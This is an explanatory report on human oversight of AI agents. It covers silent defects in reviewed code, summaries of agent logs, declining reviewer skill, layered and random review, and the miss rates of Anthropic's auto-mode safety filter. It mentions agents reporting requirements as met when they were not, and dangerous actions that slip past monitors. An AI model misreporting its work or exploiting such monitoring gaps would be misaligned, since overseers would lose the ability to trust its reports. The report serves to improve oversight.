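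### Confidence and detection

When people handed in code with a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases (34 of 43). Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect (4.30 vs. 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 vs. 3.94 in the second). An employer will therefore learn little about whether the code is right by asking reviewers if they are sure.

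Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they succeeded. However, the ratings help only when comparing the same person's work across tasks, because people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time fixing the defect, so the figures do not show that longer reviews would have caught more defects. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish successful reviews from unsuccessful ones.

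### After a visible failure

People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between. If this difference is real, a single success can undo much of the caution a failure creates. In the Berlin experiments, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover.

The evidence for such a rapid change is thin. The 11 tasks came from six people, and two more successes would have raised the rate from 9.1% to 27%. Even if all 11 results were independent, they would be compatible with a true rate from below 1% to about 41%. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Dissanayake and colleagues describe the finding as suggestive.

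Overall, participants resolved silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round (39%) about as often as those that came after it (40%). But half of the "before" tasks were in the second round, when everyone had already seen a visible failure in the first. A clearer test would randomly vary the number of correct tasks after a failure and include many more people.

### Summaries of an agent's steps

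Software can summarize the log of an agent's steps, but a summary can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent in these studies searched the web instead of writing code, but it left the same kind of log.

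In the first study, people used the ordinary log. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts were wrong, six of them because the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed the estimate. All of them had the log, but many participants found it long and repetitive.

In the second study, people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and the second was a short text with links to supporting screenshots. The third showed which of the task's requirements the agent had met and listed the assumptions it had made, such as that the family would bring no guests.

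| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows the same sensible steps whether or not the agent carried them out properly. The list of assumptions showed people choices they might not have thought to question. But each kind of summary came with its own three tasks, so easier tasks may explain some of the differences.

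For the third study, the researchers linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the full log. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this design and four with the ordinary log. They were right 37 times out of 48 with the new design and 35 with the ordinary log, so accuracy did not meaningfully improve. They found errors faster with the new design, in an average of 230 seconds compared with 271.

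When people accepted a wrong answer, however, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new design and 3.6 with the log. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed to the higher confidence. The researchers prepared the summaries by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick if the agent reported meeting it, even when it had not.

A coding agent might state in its summary that it assumed refunds count as cancelled charges, and a reviewer who read this would know to test that assumption. But an agent that had misread the requirement might instead report that it had dealt with refunds and mark that item as done.

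### Does using agents erode the skill to oversee them?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it. To judge an agent's work, people need to know the subject, question plausible answers and keep track of what the agent is doing. They maintain these skills by looking for evidence and solving problems themselves. Programmers who hand this work to an agent get less practice, and beginners may never learn these skills. Bainbridge made a similar argument about plant operators.

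Mitchell and her colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often train AI models on people's approval, so if tired operators approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later operators would then have even less reason to look closely. Evidence supports parts of this process, such as users preferring models that agree with them, but the complete loop is still a hypothesis.

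The evidence that skills decline is also incomplete. Some of it is programmers' own reports, and some comes from studies of other activities, such as one of brain activity in people writing essays with AI. The experiments by Shen and Tamkin are more relevant, but they concern learning a new skill rather than losing an old one.

The study of silent defects partly supports the argument. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Programming skill seems to help, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If frequent use quickly damaged people's ability to review code, the frequent users should have done worse. A slow decline could easily go undetected in a study this small.

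People may not adapt to agents as easily as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and its operator has to follow a plan as it unfolds. People also need to find out about mistakes in order to adapt, and someone who accepts a silent defect may not hear about it for months, by which time they have accepted many other pieces of code that seemed fine.

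The paper recommends that people regularly do some of their work without AI and record their own view before seeing the agent's. A programmer who first wrote down what a refund should do to a member's total would already have the diagnostic test for the billing task. Employers could also plant known errors in agents' work to see whether reviewers catch them, as airports do by inserting artificial weapons into X-rays. But this is a form of workplace surveillance, and if reviewers' pay depends on the results, they may look for planted errors and neglect real ones.

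### The case for selective review

Reviewing everything may be impractical even for people who have kept their skills. Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five software practitioners for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*. One estimated that reviewing an agent's work takes three to four times as long as generating it. At that rate, two hours of an agent's work would take six to eight hours to review.

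The practitioners were moving towards what Stolze and Strässle call layered supervision, in which they put more effort into specifying the task and used automatic tests and rules to reject code that broke known requirements. This left people to judge, for example, whether the design suited the rest of the system. The evidence comes from five interviews, which can show how this arrangement works but not how many errors it catches.

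Jarmak recommends using the simplest mechanism that can detect each kind of error. In the gym's billing program, a test can check that a charge and an equal refund come to zero. Once written, the test will run on every later version of the program without depending on a reviewer's attention. A person still has to decide whether a member who cancels halfway through a month deserves a refund.

Auto mode applies a similar principle to commands. It lets the agent read files and edit the project freely, and sends riskier actions through a quick filter that tends to block uncertain cases. A slower check then reviews whatever the filter blocked. In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where the agent had tried to do something dangerous, the filter alone missed about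 7% and the full system missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

Selective review is partly compatible with the erosion argument, since Mitchell and her colleagues also recommend automatic checks and reviewing related changes together. The main disagreement is over what happens to people who see only the difficult cases. They will have more time for each one, but less of the routine practice that taught earlier reviewers what normal code looks like. Employers who adopt selective review therefore have a stronger reason to give reviewers regular work without AI.

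### Random review of unflagged work

Another weakness of selective review is that people who examine only flagged cases learn how many flags were justified but not how many errors went unflagged. Anthropic's 52 dangerous cases, for example, came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. They cannot include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher than 17%.

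Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. But if the safety systems tend to miss the same actions as auto mode, the comparison will omit many of auto mode's failures.

A company can estimate what its flags miss by reviewing a random sample of unflagged work. If there are N unflagged cases and reviewers find k errors in a random sample of n, the estimated number of missed errors is

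N × k/n.

Suppose agents make 10,000 code changes in a month. Automatic checks flag 200 of them, and reviewers find that 80 of those are faulty. The reviewers also examine a random sample of 300 of the 9,800 unflagged changes and find three faulty ones. The checks therefore missed an estimated 98 faulty changes (9,800 × 3/300), so they would have caught 80 of 178, or 45%.

This estimate is rough because it depends on only three errors. The 95% confidence interval is about 20 to 280 missed errors, so the checks may have caught between 22% and 80% of the faulty changes. Even so, the company now knows that the checks probably miss a substantial number, which it could not have learned from the 200 flagged cases. If the checks had missed only 20 errors, reviewers would need to examine about 1,400 unflagged changes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

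The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 40%, close to the overall rate for silent defects in the experiment, the three errors they found would imply about 245 missed errors instead of 98. A company could estimate its reviewers' recognition rate by planting errors that are about as hard to spot as real ones.

Sampling more heavily where errors would do the most harm makes better use of reviewers' time, but the company then has to weight the results. Suppose 800 of the unflagged changes affect payments and 9,000 do not. Reviewers examine 200 from each group and find four errors among the payment changes and one among the others. The estimate is 800 × 4/200 + 9,000 × 1/200, or 61 missed errors. Treating all 400 as one random sample would double the estimate to about 122, because payment changes make up half the sample but only 8% of the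 unflagged work.

Jarmak notes that small random samples also give unsteady measurements of how well automatic checks detect rare defects. If 2% of cases are defective, a random sample of 100 will typically contain two defects, and each one the checks miss lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Adding more known defects makes the measurement steadier, but the results again need weighting to reflect ordinary work.

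Small random samples become more informative as their results accumulate. Fifty unflagged transcripts a week would come to 2,600 in a year. If reviewers would have recognised any misbehaviour but found none, the true rate would probably be below about one in 870. This works only if the agents and the checks stay much the same all year. After a major update, the company would have to start counting again.

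Human review also requires people who will keep doing it. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as each reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. They found it more stimulating after the researchers added a filter that let them choose which conversations to focus on.

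Letting reviewers choose their cases would make an estimate of missed errors unreliable, because the sample would no longer be random. An employer could assign a few random cases first and let reviewers choose the rest. It could also show them what changed because of the errors they found, which the tutors never learned.
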